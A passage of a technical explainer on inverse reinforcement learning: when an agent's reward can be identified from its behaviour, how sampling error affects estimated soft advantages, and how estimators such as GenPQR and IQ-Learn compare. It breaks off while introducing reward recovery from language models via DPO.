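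This test also helps when the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the commuter pays a deposit when she takes the local road and gets it back when she leaves the second junction by either street. Without discounting, the deposit never affects her total, so her behaviour cannot reveal the weight she places on it. The weight on driving time affects her choices, and the observer can determine it if τ is known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the combinations of weights that behaviour leaves undetermined depend on the features and the environment, but not on the agent's true weights.

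### Using known rewards to find the state values

An observer who knows the reward of one action in every state can fill in the missing state values. Economists call this an anchor action. Kang's example is a model of bus maintenance in which a manager decides whether to replace an engine, and the cost of replacement is known. If a₀ is the anchor action in state s, rearranging the reward formula gives

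V_soft(s) = r(s, a₀) − τ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action. For γ below 1 it has exactly one solution, and the reward formula then gives the rewards of all the other actions.

If the observer knows that the highway takes 12 minutes and Oak Street takes 6, the value of the second junction is −6 + 1.31 = −4.69 and the value of the first is −12 + 1.55 = −10.45. The formula then gives −6 for the local road and −5 for Elm Street, and both are correct.

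*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to cases where the average reward over several actions is known. For example, researchers might have one set of medical records showing doctors' decisions and another showing patients' outcomes. If the doctors in both sets follow the same policy and the outcome measures the reward, the average outcome for each type of patient supplies the missing number for that state, so the researchers do not need to know the reward of any single treatment.

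The anchor's reward is often a convention, however. Economists commonly set the reward for doing nothing to zero. Kang says this normalization does not restrict the preferences the model can represent, which is true for behaviour in the present environment. If the observer sets the rewards for the highway and Oak Street to zero, the method gives a reward of zero for the local road and 1 for Elm Street. These rewards reproduce all the commuter's probabilities, and the local road's ordinary gap over the highway is still one minute.

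The convention matters if the roads change. Suppose a new bridge connects the end of the local road directly to the commuter's home. The local road then takes 6 minutes and the highway 12, but the inferred rewards are zero for both, so the observer would predict that she will use the two roads equally. To predict her choice correctly, the observer needs the true rewards of the anchor actions or a record of her choices under different conditions.

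## Identifying the reward with a second environment, discount rate or horizon

Suppose the observer waits until the bridge opens and then watches the commuter again. The local road now leads straight home, and she takes it on 99.75% of her trips. At τ = 1, her log odds of taking it are 6. Neither road leads to a further choice, so the whole gap comes from driving time, and the local road must be six minutes faster than the highway.

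Before the bridge opened, the soft gap was only 1.31, so the second junction's soft value must have been 1.31 − 6 = −4.69, which could not be determined from the old record alone. Adding this value to the myopic rewards of −0.31 and −1.31 gives −5 for Elm Street and −6 for Oak Street, which are the true driving times with a minus sign.

More trips on the old roads could not have shown this. A longer record gives more precise probabilities, but all the rewards that fit the old policy imply the same probabilities. The bridge changed what follows the local road but not the time on the road itself, so the change in her choices came entirely from the future part of the value. The observer still can't determine one number, an amount of time added equally to both roads from the first junction. Adding ten minutes to both would not change her choices, because she has to take one of them on every trip.

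### Two policies with one reward

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two agents have the same reward and the same known temperature, but different transition probabilities or discount factors. They can also be one agent before and after a change. The reward formula applies to both:

r(s, a) = τ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)]

r(s, a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

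Here v₁ and v₂ are the agents' soft values, and E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next states in their environments. Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward:

v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] = τ log[π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)]

The observer knows everything in this equation except the soft values. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so |S| states and |A| actions give |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. For example, ten states and five actions give 50 equations in 20 unknowns.

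However many equations there are, one freedom remains when γ is below 1. Adding c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂), and changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems value-distinguishing if this is the only freedom. Formally, if two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. For a value-distinguishing pair, the reward that fits both policies is unique up to a constant. If no reward fits both, one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

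*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland, Viano and colleagues, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with 2|S| columns, and the pair is value-distinguishing exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, reducing the share of random moves from 40% in one problem to 20% in the other was enough to meet the condition.

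The method also works for agents whose objective includes a KL penalty. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) gives the reward formula with log(π/π_ref) in place of log π. If both agents share a reference policy, it cancels in the subtraction.

### Changing only the discount factor

An agent with τ = 1 moves between two states, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. It earns 1 per step in A and 0 per step in B, whichever action it takes. Both states offer the same choice of next state, so their soft values differ only by the difference in current reward, which is 1. The agent's log-odds of choosing A therefore equal γ. It chooses A 62.2% of the time with γ = 0.5 and 71.1% of the time with γ = 0.9.

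An observer who sees only the agent with γ = 0.5 can't tell whether it likes being in A or moving there. A reward of 0.5 for any action that leads to A, and nothing for being in A, would also produce 62.2%. But this reward would produce 62.2% at every discount factor, so an observer who also sees the agent with γ = 0.9 can rule it out.

The equations lead to the same conclusion without any guess about the form of the reward. Let d₁ be the soft value of A minus the soft value of B for the agent with γ = 0.5, and d₂ the same difference for the agent with γ = 0.9. Comparing staying with switching in A gives

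0.9d₂ − 0.5d₁ = 0.4

and comparing staying in A with staying in B gives

0.5d₁ − 0.1d₂ = 0.4

Adding the two equations gives d₂ = 1, so d₁ = 1. The reward formula then gives both actions a reward 1 higher in A than in B, and only the overall constant is undetermined. The equations have a single solution for any two different discount factors.

Observing the agent at a second discount factor adds no information about the reward if the agent's actions don't affect its future states. Suppose a coin toss decides the next state, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses by immediate reward alone at every discount factor. With the rewards above, it would choose to stay half the time in each state. The observer would learn that the two actions earn the same reward within each state, but not how the rewards in A and B compare. The reward in A could be 1 higher than in B, or 10 lower.

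Rolland and colleagues give a condition that covers both cases. They subtract the transition matrix of each other action from that of one chosen action and stack the differences into a single matrix. Changing the discount factor identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank |S| − 1, which is 1 with two states. The matrix has rank 1 when the agent can stay or switch and rank 0 when a coin decides, so the change identifies the reward only in the first case.

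Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They searched for a reward that reproduced a given policy, starting from six random guesses. With one policy, at γ = 0.95, the search matched the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When they added a policy for γ = 0.25, the search consistently found the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

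All of this requires the observer to know the discount factors. If the observer of the two agents above assumed 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.5 and 0.9, a reward of 0.5 for being in A plus 0.45 for moving there would fit both policies exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a similar toy problem with two observed policies, where every assumed pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted. About 40% of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks. In more constrained problems, the observer can sometimes identify the discount factors as well as the reward. In the paper's main test problems, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

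### Nearly identical environments

A pair of problems can satisfy the rank condition and still be almost useless in practice. In the example with two states, the solution for d₁ divides by the difference between the discount factors. If estimation errors raise the right-hand sides of both equations by 0.02, the error in d₁ is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. For discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, the error is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is twice the true value of d₁.

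Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the coefficient matrix, which measure how much the matrix's output changes when the unknowns change in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. If the largest is many times the second smallest, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

The rank test itself is unreliable when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, since a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues give a safer version. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (in spectral norm), the true problems pass the test whenever the second-smallest singular value exceeds

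ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

With five actions and discount factors of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8ε.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which the observer ranks the two states in the wrong order. An agent with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1 again earns 1 in A and 0 in B. In one environment, the next state is B with probability 75% whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 25%, except that one action in B raises it by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But a reward of −1 in A and 0 in B fits the agent's policy exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in the second.

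If β is 1%, the agent avoids that action 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% of the time under the reversed reward. Distinguishing the two would take on the order of 100,000 choices. Mistaking the reversed reward for the true one would matter a great deal in an environment where the agent could choose its next state freely, because an agent with the reversed reward would go to the worse state 71% of the time.

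### One agent with a deadline

A single agent can supply the necessary variation if it has a limited number of decisions and its reward for each action stays the same. On the last decision, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the value of the final state. On earlier decisions it also considers later rewards, so its policy changes over time.

Suppose the agent that can stay or switch has γ = 0.9 and makes only two decisions, and the final state has no value. It chooses evenly on the last decision, so both actions earn the same reward. On the first decision, it goes to A 71.1% of the time, so the log-odds of going to A are 0.9. Dividing by γ gives 1, so being in A is worth 1 more than being in B.

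For longer problems, let v(s) be the soft value of state s when one decision remains, and let g be the known value of the final state. The policy at the last decision gives the reward in terms of v:

r(s, a) = τ log π_last(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[g(s′)]

Cao and colleagues then choose any sequence of actions and apply the reward formula backwards along it. This expresses the soft value of the starting state as a known number plus a weighted sum of the unknown v(s). The weight on each state is the expected discounted number of visits to it under that sequence. The starting state has the same soft value whichever sequence they choose, so each sequence adds one linear equation for v.

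Whether this succeeds depends on two conditions, full access and full action-rank. Full access means that the agent could be in any state when it makes its last decision. Each sequence of actions gives a row of visit weights, and full action-rank means that |S| of these rows are linearly independent. In the two-decision example starting from A, staying gives the row (1.9, 0) and switching gives (1, 0.9), which are independent. Cao and colleagues prove that full access at some horizon is necessary to identify the reward. If the problem has full access at the observed horizon, the policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the problem also has full action-rank.

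A problem that alternates between two groups of states never has full access. For example, if a worker is always at work by day and at home by night, adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward leaves the discounted total over a day and the following night unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the worker's choices how much better one setting is than the other.

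*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) had already solved the case of deterministic transitions with no final reward. In that case, with τ = 1 and a fixed starting state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log of the ratio between two trajectories' probabilities is therefore the difference between their total rewards, a property that Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. Recovering the reward for each action (strong identifiability) requires trajectories that combine the actions in enough different ways.

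Kim and colleagues prove that, if the agent can get from every state and action to every other, a long enough horizon identifies the reward exactly when the lengths of all the loops the agent can travel have no common factor above 1. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because staying put is a loop of length 1. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stay put. Cao and colleagues add that if the agent can stay put at the starting state and reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 decisions are enough.

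Even weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is completely random, and a state worth 10 more than the others has no effect on behaviour. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions if the agent has enough control. In every state, it must have at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

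### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state may need just one policy. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, and any soft gap between them comes from the future:

τ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ (E[V_soft(s′)|s, a] − E[V_soft(s′)|s, b])

In the problem with states A and B, the agent with γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, so A must be worth 1 more than B. Rolland and colleagues point out that the general condition for this to work is the same as when only the discount factor changes, namely that the stacked differences between transition matrices have rank |S| − 1.

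The assumption can easily be wrong. If the agent actually earned 0.5 for moving to A and nothing for being there, its policy would be the same, and the observer would infer the wrong reward. Some policies contradict the assumption. For example, if an agent stayed 62% of the time in both states, the observer would have to conclude that each state was better than the other.

In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine, who developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, gave a condition for recovering such rewards. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, and the condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states. Cao and colleagues object that this does not make the role of actions clear enough. If the agent has only one action, random transitions can link every state, but its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. They prove that the condition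 is necessary and sufficient if the transitions are deterministic or if the number of independent actions equals the number of possible next states.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider state-only rewards, but for agents without an entropy bonus. As Cao and colleagues describe the result, an observer who sees the agent act in several suitably chosen environments can recover the reward up to a scale and a shift. For example, an experimenter could offer a greedy agent a choice between state C for certain and a gamble between A and B, then adjust the odds of the gamble until the agent switches its choice. The odds at which it switches show where C's reward lies between those of A and B.

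For a soft-optimal agent, a known temperature fixes the scale, and two environments are typically enough because the policy gives equations instead of inequalities.

Some parts of a reward can't be identified with any number of environments. Suppose the commuter dislikes rain equally on every road. She can't influence the weather, so her dislike never affects her choice of road, and its strength can't be inferred from her trips. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

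Knowing which features enter the reward can identify it even when two environments alone cannot. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so the system of equations needed rank 799 to identify the reward up to a constant, but two environments gave only rank 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment. Adding the three weights as unknowns gave a system with 803 unknowns and rank 803, so the weights had exactly one solution. This also fixed the constant, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state.

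*Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives similar linear-algebra tests for soft-optimal agents that make a fixed number of decisions, including cases where the observer knows the features of the reward.

### Using a recovered reward in a new environment

An observer who knows the reward up to a constant can predict the agent's behaviour in any discounted environment that never ends, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the agent's policy there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed earlier that the observer must also know at least this much to predict behaviour exactly for all transition probabilities in a neighbourhood of some point.

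An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a particular new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that two observed agents are enough to predict behaviour in a third environment exactly when observing an agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. For example, the observer could not identify the firm's reward without the features, but every reward that fitted the two observed environments also gave the right policy in a third, where productivity was far more volatile. In another test, a robot moved on a grid with changing wind, which is an exogenous variable. Agents from four environments with different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, and further agents added nothing.

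These results assume that the reward for an action stays the same when the transition probabilities change. If the reward depends on the next state, its average can change with them. Redistributing the reward over next states can then keep the old average while giving the new one any value. Skalse and colleagues prove this by writing the two averages as linear equations in the rewards of the possible next states. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

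Even perfect knowledge of the soft Q-values would not help, because they contain only the old average reward. Subtracting the two reward formulas also fails if the average reward differs between the environments. Changing only the discount factor avoids this problem, but the observer then learns only the average reward under the present transition probabilities.

For rewards that depend only on the state and action, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how well an approximately correct reward transfers. The changes to the reward that one environment leaves open form a subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. They measure the difference between two environments by the principal angles between their subspaces. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces include adding a constant, so the second-smallest angle, θ, matters. If each observed agent is within δ of optimal under the recovered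 reward, training a new agent on that reward in any environment loses at most

δ / [C sin²(θ/2)]

where C depends on the regularizer and the problem. The loss includes the entropy bonus. Halving a small angle makes the limit about four times as large. In the example with the reversed reward, θ shrinks with β, so the limit becomes useless as the two environments become alike.

The guarantee is very conservative for Shannon entropy. Its bound includes the factor exp(2R/[τ(1 − γ)]), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million, and it grows as the temperature τ falls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case bounds and may be far from tight.

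They also prove that a reward learned from one agent can't transfer exactly to every nearby environment, but that the loss from using it is small if the new environment is similar enough to the old one. If the observed agent is exactly optimal for the recovered reward, the bound on this loss is proportional to the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the two environments.

In simulations, they recovered rewards from two agents on a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the wind's strength and used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each agent. They then trained new agents on these rewards in a south wind, and in still air with the effects of the actions rearranged. Stronger winds made the two original environments more different, and the recovered rewards transferred better to both new ones.

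## Estimating advantages from a finite record of behaviour

So far the observer has mostly known the agent's action probabilities exactly, but in practice the observer must estimate them from a finite record of states and actions. The estimated soft advantage is τ times the logarithm of the estimated π(a|s). To get rewards, the observer must also choose a normalization, such as a known reward for one action in each state, and solve for the state values. The main difficulty is the logarithm, which turns a small error in the probability of a rare action into a large error in its advantage.

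### The sampling error of a log-probability

If there are only a few states, the observer can estimate π(a|s) by counting how often the agent took a on its visits to s. Over n visits, the observed share has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the true probability. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a small error in the share becomes 1/p times as large in the logarithm. The standard error of the log-probability is therefore about

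√[(1 − p)/(np)]

and the standard error of the soft advantage is τ times this. For a rare action, it is roughly τ divided by the square root of the number of times the action appears.

Suppose the agent visits a state 10,000 times. An action with probability 0.01 appears about 100 times, so the error in its soft advantage is about 0.1τ. An action with probability 0.0001 appears once on average. It has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case its estimated advantage is minus infinity. The formula, which would give an error of about τ, does not apply here because it assumes that the error in the share is small compared with p.

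For the gap between two actions that appear kₐ and k_b times, the standard error is

τ √(1/kₐ + 1/k_b)

If the commuter takes the local road on 788 of 1,000 trips and the highway on 212, the estimated soft gap at τ = 1 is 1.31 minutes, with a standard error of 0.08. Both formulas assume that the policy stays the same and that, given the state, each choice is independent of earlier ones.

Most of the error comes from the rarer action, so large advantage gaps are the hardest to measure. The table shows how many visits the observer needs for a standard error of 0.1τ when there are two actions.

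| True gap | Probability of the worse action | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 27% | 510 |
| 3τ | 4.7% | 2,200 |
| 5τ | 0.67% | 15,000 |
| 10τ | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |

For large gaps, widening the gap by τ multiplies the number of visits needed by about e. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as widening the gap, because this number depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature.

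### Actions missing from the record

A common way to avoid infinite estimates is to add a small number to every count. Suppose an action never appears in 10,000 visits and the agent nearly always takes the best action. Adding 1 to every count puts the missing action about 9.2τ below the best one, while adding 0.01 puts it 13.8τ below. The difference comes only from the number the observer chose to add. The record does support a lower limit on the gap. If the action's probability were above 0.0003, it would have had about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so the gap is probably at least 8.1τ.

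With many or continuous states, the observer cannot estimate the action probabilities by counting actions in each state and has to fit a classifier that predicts the action from the state. The classifier can combine information from similar states, which reduces the sampling error, but it also assigns a probability to every action in states with no data. Suppose a driver always leaves between 7 and 8 in the morning, and her log-odds of taking a back road rise from 1 to 1.5 over that hour. A classifier whose log-odds are linear in time predicts log-odds of 3 at 11. That figure depends on the assumption of linearity, and a classifier of another form would give a different one.

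Even where there are data, training barely penalizes errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If an action's true probability is 0.0001 and the classifier gives it 0.00001, the average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.00014 per visit, but the action's soft advantage is wrong by 2.3τ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping very small probabilities to keep the logarithms stable. Clipping at 0.001 gives every action with a lower estimated probability the same soft advantage, −6.9τ, however bad the action is.

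### From log-probabilities to rewards

The same paper gives a procedure for recovering rewards, called GenPQR, which needs only a classifier and ordinary regressions. The observer has recorded steps (s, a, s′) and knows γ. The normalization consists of a policy μ, which the observer chooses, and the average reward g(s) that μ would earn in each state. If μ always takes one action, that action is an anchor with a known reward. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. With the temperature written out, the steps are:

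1. Fit a classifier π̂ that predicts the action from the state, and calculate û(s, a) = τ log π̂(a|s).
2. Set Q(s, a) = 0 for every state and action.
3. For each recorded step, calculate the target û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′, b).
4. Fit a regression that predicts the target from s and a, and use its predictions as the new Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Q stops changing.
6. Calculate the reward r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

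This Q is different from the agent's own Q-function. Its average under μ is the negative of the agent's soft value, so step 6 is the earlier reward formula in another form.

With the commuter's earlier anchors, the highway (−12) and Oak Street (−6), and exact probabilities, Q is 5.69 for Elm Street and 4.69 for Oak Street. At the first junction, Q is −0.24 + 12 + 4.69 = 16.45 for the local road and −1.55 + 12 = 10.45 for the highway. Step 6 then gives the local road a reward of 16.45 − 10.45 − 12 = −6, as before. If the observer instead requires the rewards in each state to sum to zero, the rewards are 0.25 for the local road, −0.25 for the highway, 0.5 for Elm Street and −0.5 for Oak Street. These are not the true rewards, but under them the local road followed by Elm Street is still one minute better than the highway.

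Step 3 uses the one recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states. This causes no bias, because the target is fixed before the regression, and a regression estimates the average of its targets. Searching directly for the Q that minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the recorded steps does cause bias. Kang shows that this method adds γ² times the variance of the next state's value to the quantity being minimized, however long the record is. If that value is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and γ = 0.9, the correct Q still has an average squared difference of 0.81. The search therefore favours a Q that varies too little between states.

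The repeated regressions can also diverge if the functions they fit are too restricted. Kang gives an example for a closely related method. The agent moves from one state to another and stays there, and all rewards are zero. The observer's estimate is θ for the starting state and must be twice that, 2θ, for the other. With γ = 0.99, the target for the starting state is 1.98θ, almost twice its current estimate. If 99% of the data come from that state, each round of regression multiplies θ by about 1.94, even though the correct value is θ = 0. Regressions that could fit the two values separately would converge.

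*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns state values only from steps where the agent took the anchor action. In a simulated environment, with 200 recorded trajectories and the anchor action taken in 16% of steps, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor share of 25%, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. The correlation between true and estimated rewards was 0.73 for both methods, so considerable error remained even with the larger record.

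GenPQR outperformed DeepPQR by a wider margin as the number of actions grew, because GenPQR's regressions use every step. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, the record contained only about 800 anchor steps. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

In another experiment with 20 actions, g came from a second data set of outcomes, like the medical records described earlier, instead of from an anchor. With 100 outcome trajectories, this was about as accurate as using the anchor, and with 5,000 it cut GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210.

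### How quickly the error shrinks

The theoretical guarantees for these methods mostly concern an average error in which each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it. For estimates from counts, the sampling formula gives a simple result for this average. If a state has m actions and n visits, the weighted mean squared error of the soft advantages is

Σₐ p(a) × τ²[1 − p(a)]/[n p(a)] = τ²(m − 1)/n

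The probabilities cancel when each action's squared error is weighted by how often the agent takes that action. With five actions and 10,000 visits, the root-mean-square error is 0.02τ, even if one action is so rare that its own estimate is useless. An observer with a small average error can therefore predict the agent's usual behaviour, but may not have measured the large advantage gaps accurately.

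Belomestny and colleagues analyse a two-step method that first estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity. Among all the rewards that fit this policy, it then picks the one with the smallest mean square over the agent's long-run behaviour. This reward is unique for γ below 1. If every action leads back to the same state, the method subtracts from τ log π its average, so the rewards equal the version of the soft advantage that averages to zero. The least-squares rule is another normalization, so the estimate converges to the reward that the rule selects, which may not be the agent's own.

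For a policy described by a fixed number of parameters, the mean squared error in the reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length of the record. This result assumes that the observer knows γ and τ, that the agent's behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern at a steady rate, and that every candidate policy gives each action at least some minimum probability. The error is larger if the agent moves slowly between different parts of the state space, because consecutive observations then add less new information.

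If the observer knows only that the soft Q-values vary smoothly with a continuous state, learning is slower. For a state with k dimensions and Q-values with b derivatives, the squared error falls as

N^(−2b/(2b + k))

apart from logarithmic factors. With b = 2, halving the root-mean-square error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it knows the state-dependent part of the reward.

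These rates are for an exact least-squares calculation, which requires the transition probabilities and the long-run distribution of states. A version that the observer can compute from data uses a second, independent record of the same length and approximates the transitions with a set of basis functions. One term in its error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be much smaller.

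The minimum action probability also matters. With m actions and a largest gap of G, the soft-optimal policy may give an action a probability as low as

1/[1 + (m − 1) exp(G/τ)]

or about 1 in 88,000 for five actions and G = 10τ. The guarantee for GenPQR contains one over the square root of the minimum probability, which is about 300 here. Belomestny and colleagues bound the same kind of average error in the log-probabilities with only a logarithmic factor, about 4 in this case, so the larger factor probably comes from the method of proof.

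GenPQR's limit also includes the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), which is harder to avoid. If the agent takes the anchor action only 1% of the time, this factor is 10. A poorly measured anchor shifts the rewards of all the other actions in its state, so the observer should choose a common action as the anchor if its reward is known.

### Rewards built from known features

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of k known features, such as minutes of driving and tolls. The observer knows how the environment works and has n independent trajectories. The method, min-max IRL, looks for weights whose soft-optimal policy produces the same average feature totals as those trajectories.

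They prove that if some set of weights describes the agent exactly, the KL divergence between the agent's trajectories and those of the fitted policy falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. Earlier guarantees gave a rate of 1/√n, at which cutting the divergence by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many trajectories instead of ten times as many. If no weights fit exactly, the method approaches the best fit at the same 1/n rate. The result requires every combination of weights to affect behaviour, which rules out features like the commuter's refundable deposit. It also requires a minimum number of trajectories, which grows as the temperature falls.

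The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, but the proof measures it by how much the error affects behaviour. Suppose there is one decision, with a reward of θ for one action and zero for the other, and the agent takes the first with probability p. The guarantee then has the form

(θ̂ − θ)² × p(1 − p)/τ ≈ τ/n

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. This puts the error in θ at about τ/√[np(1 − p)], which is the counting formula for the gap between two actions. The faster rate therefore does not make a large gap any easier to measure from the one decision where it occurs.

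Shared features can make advantages easier to estimate. If the commuter cares only about time, the observer can learn the weight she puts on a minute from her choices between similar streets, then calculate that an hour's detour is 60τ worse at τ = 1, even though no record would ever include that detour. This is still extrapolation, and it fails if, for example, her dislike of a drive grows faster than its length.

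With deterministic transitions, min-max IRL gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed actions most likely, and no estimator can beat its rate by more than logarithmic factors. With random transitions, the two methods differ because the feature totals in the record depend partly on chance. For example, a driver may have met unusually light traffic on the recorded days. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it uses only the driver's choices, but its objective can have several local optima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both as accurate as possible and practical to compute when transitions are random.

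### Confidence intervals for averages

An observer may not need every advantage. For example, a clinic might only want to know how much value doctors would expect to lose if one treatment became unavailable. This is an average over many states, so the observer can estimate it more precisely than the individual advantages. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives confidence intervals for such quantities, which remain valid when the observer estimates the policy with flexible machine learning.

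The method starts with the estimate that treats log π̂ as the reward, then adds a correction. One part of the correction compares the recorded actions with the fitted policy's predictions, giving more weight to the actions that most affect the final estimate. Another part does the same for the transitions. After the correction, errors in the fitted models affect the estimate only through their squares and products, so moderate errors have little effect. The remaining sampling error shrinks as 1/√n.

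The intervals are large-sample approximations and require fitting the models on separate data. The proof assumes that all action probabilities are above some positive minimum, so it does not address actions missing from the record.

### A short history of the estimators

The oldest of these methods come from economics. In 1987, Rust estimated the parameters of a bus manager's reward by maximum likelihood, solving the soft Bellman equation again for every trial set of parameters. Kang explains that the computation needed to do this on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Like GenPQR, Hotz and Miller's 1993 method starts from the observed choice probabilities, but it needs an accurate transition model to calculate rewards.

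Ziebart's maximum-entropy methods estimate reward weights by matching features. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Kang points out that the classifier learns a ratio of visit frequencies, not a reward. Adversarial IRL restricts the form of its classifier so that the classifier's score is the soft advantage under the conditions described earlier.

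IQ-Learn, introduced by Garg and colleagues in 2021, estimates soft Q-values directly and calculates the reward from them with the soft Bellman equation.

| Method | What it estimates | What determines the state values |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's method | Reward parameters | The assumed form of the reward |
| Hotz–Miller | Value differences, then rewards | A known reward for one action |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Reward weights | The chosen features |
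| Generative adversarial imitation learning | The policy | Nothing |
| Adversarial IRL | The soft advantage | Further assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the state |
| IQ-Learn | Soft Q-values | A penalty on large rewards |
| GenPQR | Log-probabilities, then rewards | A known average reward |

Kang shows that adding any function of the state to IQ-Learn's Q-values leaves the main part of its objective unchanged, so the choice among them depends only on the penalty. The simplest penalty is proportional to the squared reward, much like the least-squares rule of Belomestny and colleagues. However, they apply their rule after fitting the policy, so it can't alter the estimated gaps in soft value. IQ-Learn applies its penalty while fitting the policy, so a strong penalty can shrink those gaps.

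## Reading advantages from trained language models

An observer who has a language model's weights can compute the probability of each action, meaning each possible next token, directly rather than estimating it from a finite record. Running the same text through the reference model gives the reference probabilities needed for the log-ratio. This removes sampling error, but the recovered advantages may still be wrong if training didn't bring the model close to the optimum that the recovery formula assumes, or if the observer has the wrong reference model.

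### Comparing whole responses

In text generation, the state is the text so far and each action appends a token, so transitions are deterministic. The process stops when the model produces an end marker. Rewards are normally undiscounted, and often the only reward comes when a grader scores the complete response.

A coarser description treats the whole response as one action. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from this description. Until then, developers usually trained a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trained the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty. For a response y to a prompt x, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

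r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

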